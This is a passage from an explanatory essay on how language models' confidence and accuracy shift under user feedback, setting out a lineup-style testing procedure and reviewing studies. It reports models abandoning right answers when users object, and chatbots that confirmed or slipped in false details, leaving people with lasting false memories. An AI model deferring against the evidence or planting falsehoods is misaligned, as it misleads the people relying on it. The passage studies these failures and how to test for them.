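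*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes that confidence should match accuracy throughout a conversation, not only at the start. This check is useful, but it would not reveal the problem with the model in the example. If the model reported 50% confidence after switching, it would be perfectly calibrated both times, even though the objections had reduced its right answers by 30. The tester also needs to report accuracy before and after the objection.

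Confidence can also drift when a user neither agrees nor objects. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the influence of a model's own earlier answers by following up only with requests for more detail. If confidence changes after these requests, deference to the user's opinion can't explain it. The change might still be warranted if the model recalls something relevant as it elaborates, so the tester should check whether accuracy changes too.

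Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers little evidence that training a model to agree with users makes its confidence less accurate in general. After such training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38).

### A lineup procedure for models

A tester can adapt the rules for lineups to a language model. Unlike the police, she can copy a conversation at any point and give each copy different feedback, so she can compare the effects of that feedback on the same model starting from the same state.

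1. Ask the question and record the model's confidence at once, before any comment. Read it from the probabilities or ask for it in a separate copy, so that the model cannot see the rating later.
2. Continue in several copies. In one, say nothing about the answer and ask for the confidence again. In the others, ask a neutral follow-up question, agree, express doubt, or suggest a particular wrong answer.
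3. Use the same wording for right and wrong answers. If another model plays the user, do not give it the answer key, because it could give hints as the people running lineups did.
4. In a further copy, supply real evidence, such as a relevant document or an adviser whose accuracy the tester has measured. A model that ignores all objections would pass a test of resistance to pressure but fail this one.
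5. Compare the changes in confidence and accuracy with those in the copy that received no comment, separately for answers that were right and wrong at first.

The model experiments above measure a model's confidence after feedback. To follow Wells and Bradfield more closely, the tester would also ask how confident the model had been when it first answered. The model should give the same reply whether the user has agreed, objected or said nothing. If it reports higher initial confidence after the user agrees, it is reconstructing that confidence from the feedback. The tester must keep the first rating out of the context, or the model could read it.

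### When the chatbot questions the witness

People can also receive feedback from a model. In a 2024 experiment by Chan and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a robbery. All but a control group then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car when they had arrived on foot. Participants answered in a survey, to a scripted chatbot, or to a language-model chatbot that could confirm and expand on their wrong answers.

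People who talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The survey asked the same misleading questions, so the difference between those last two groups shows the effect of the conversation. A week later, the number of false memories in the language model group had not fallen, and that group was still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. The misleading questions supplied the false detail directly, unlike the word lists that lead people to remember an associated word.

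Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 with articles instead of a crime video. A chatbot that slipped false information into a discussion of an article produced more false memories than a misleading summary did.

The chatbot in the first experiment broke the rules for a fair lineup by suggesting the answer and then confirming it. A chatbot that interviews witnesses should ask open questions, record each answer with the witness's confidence, and not comment on whether the answer is right. Its developers should also keep the police's theory of the case out of its prompt, so that it can't hint at the suspect's name.
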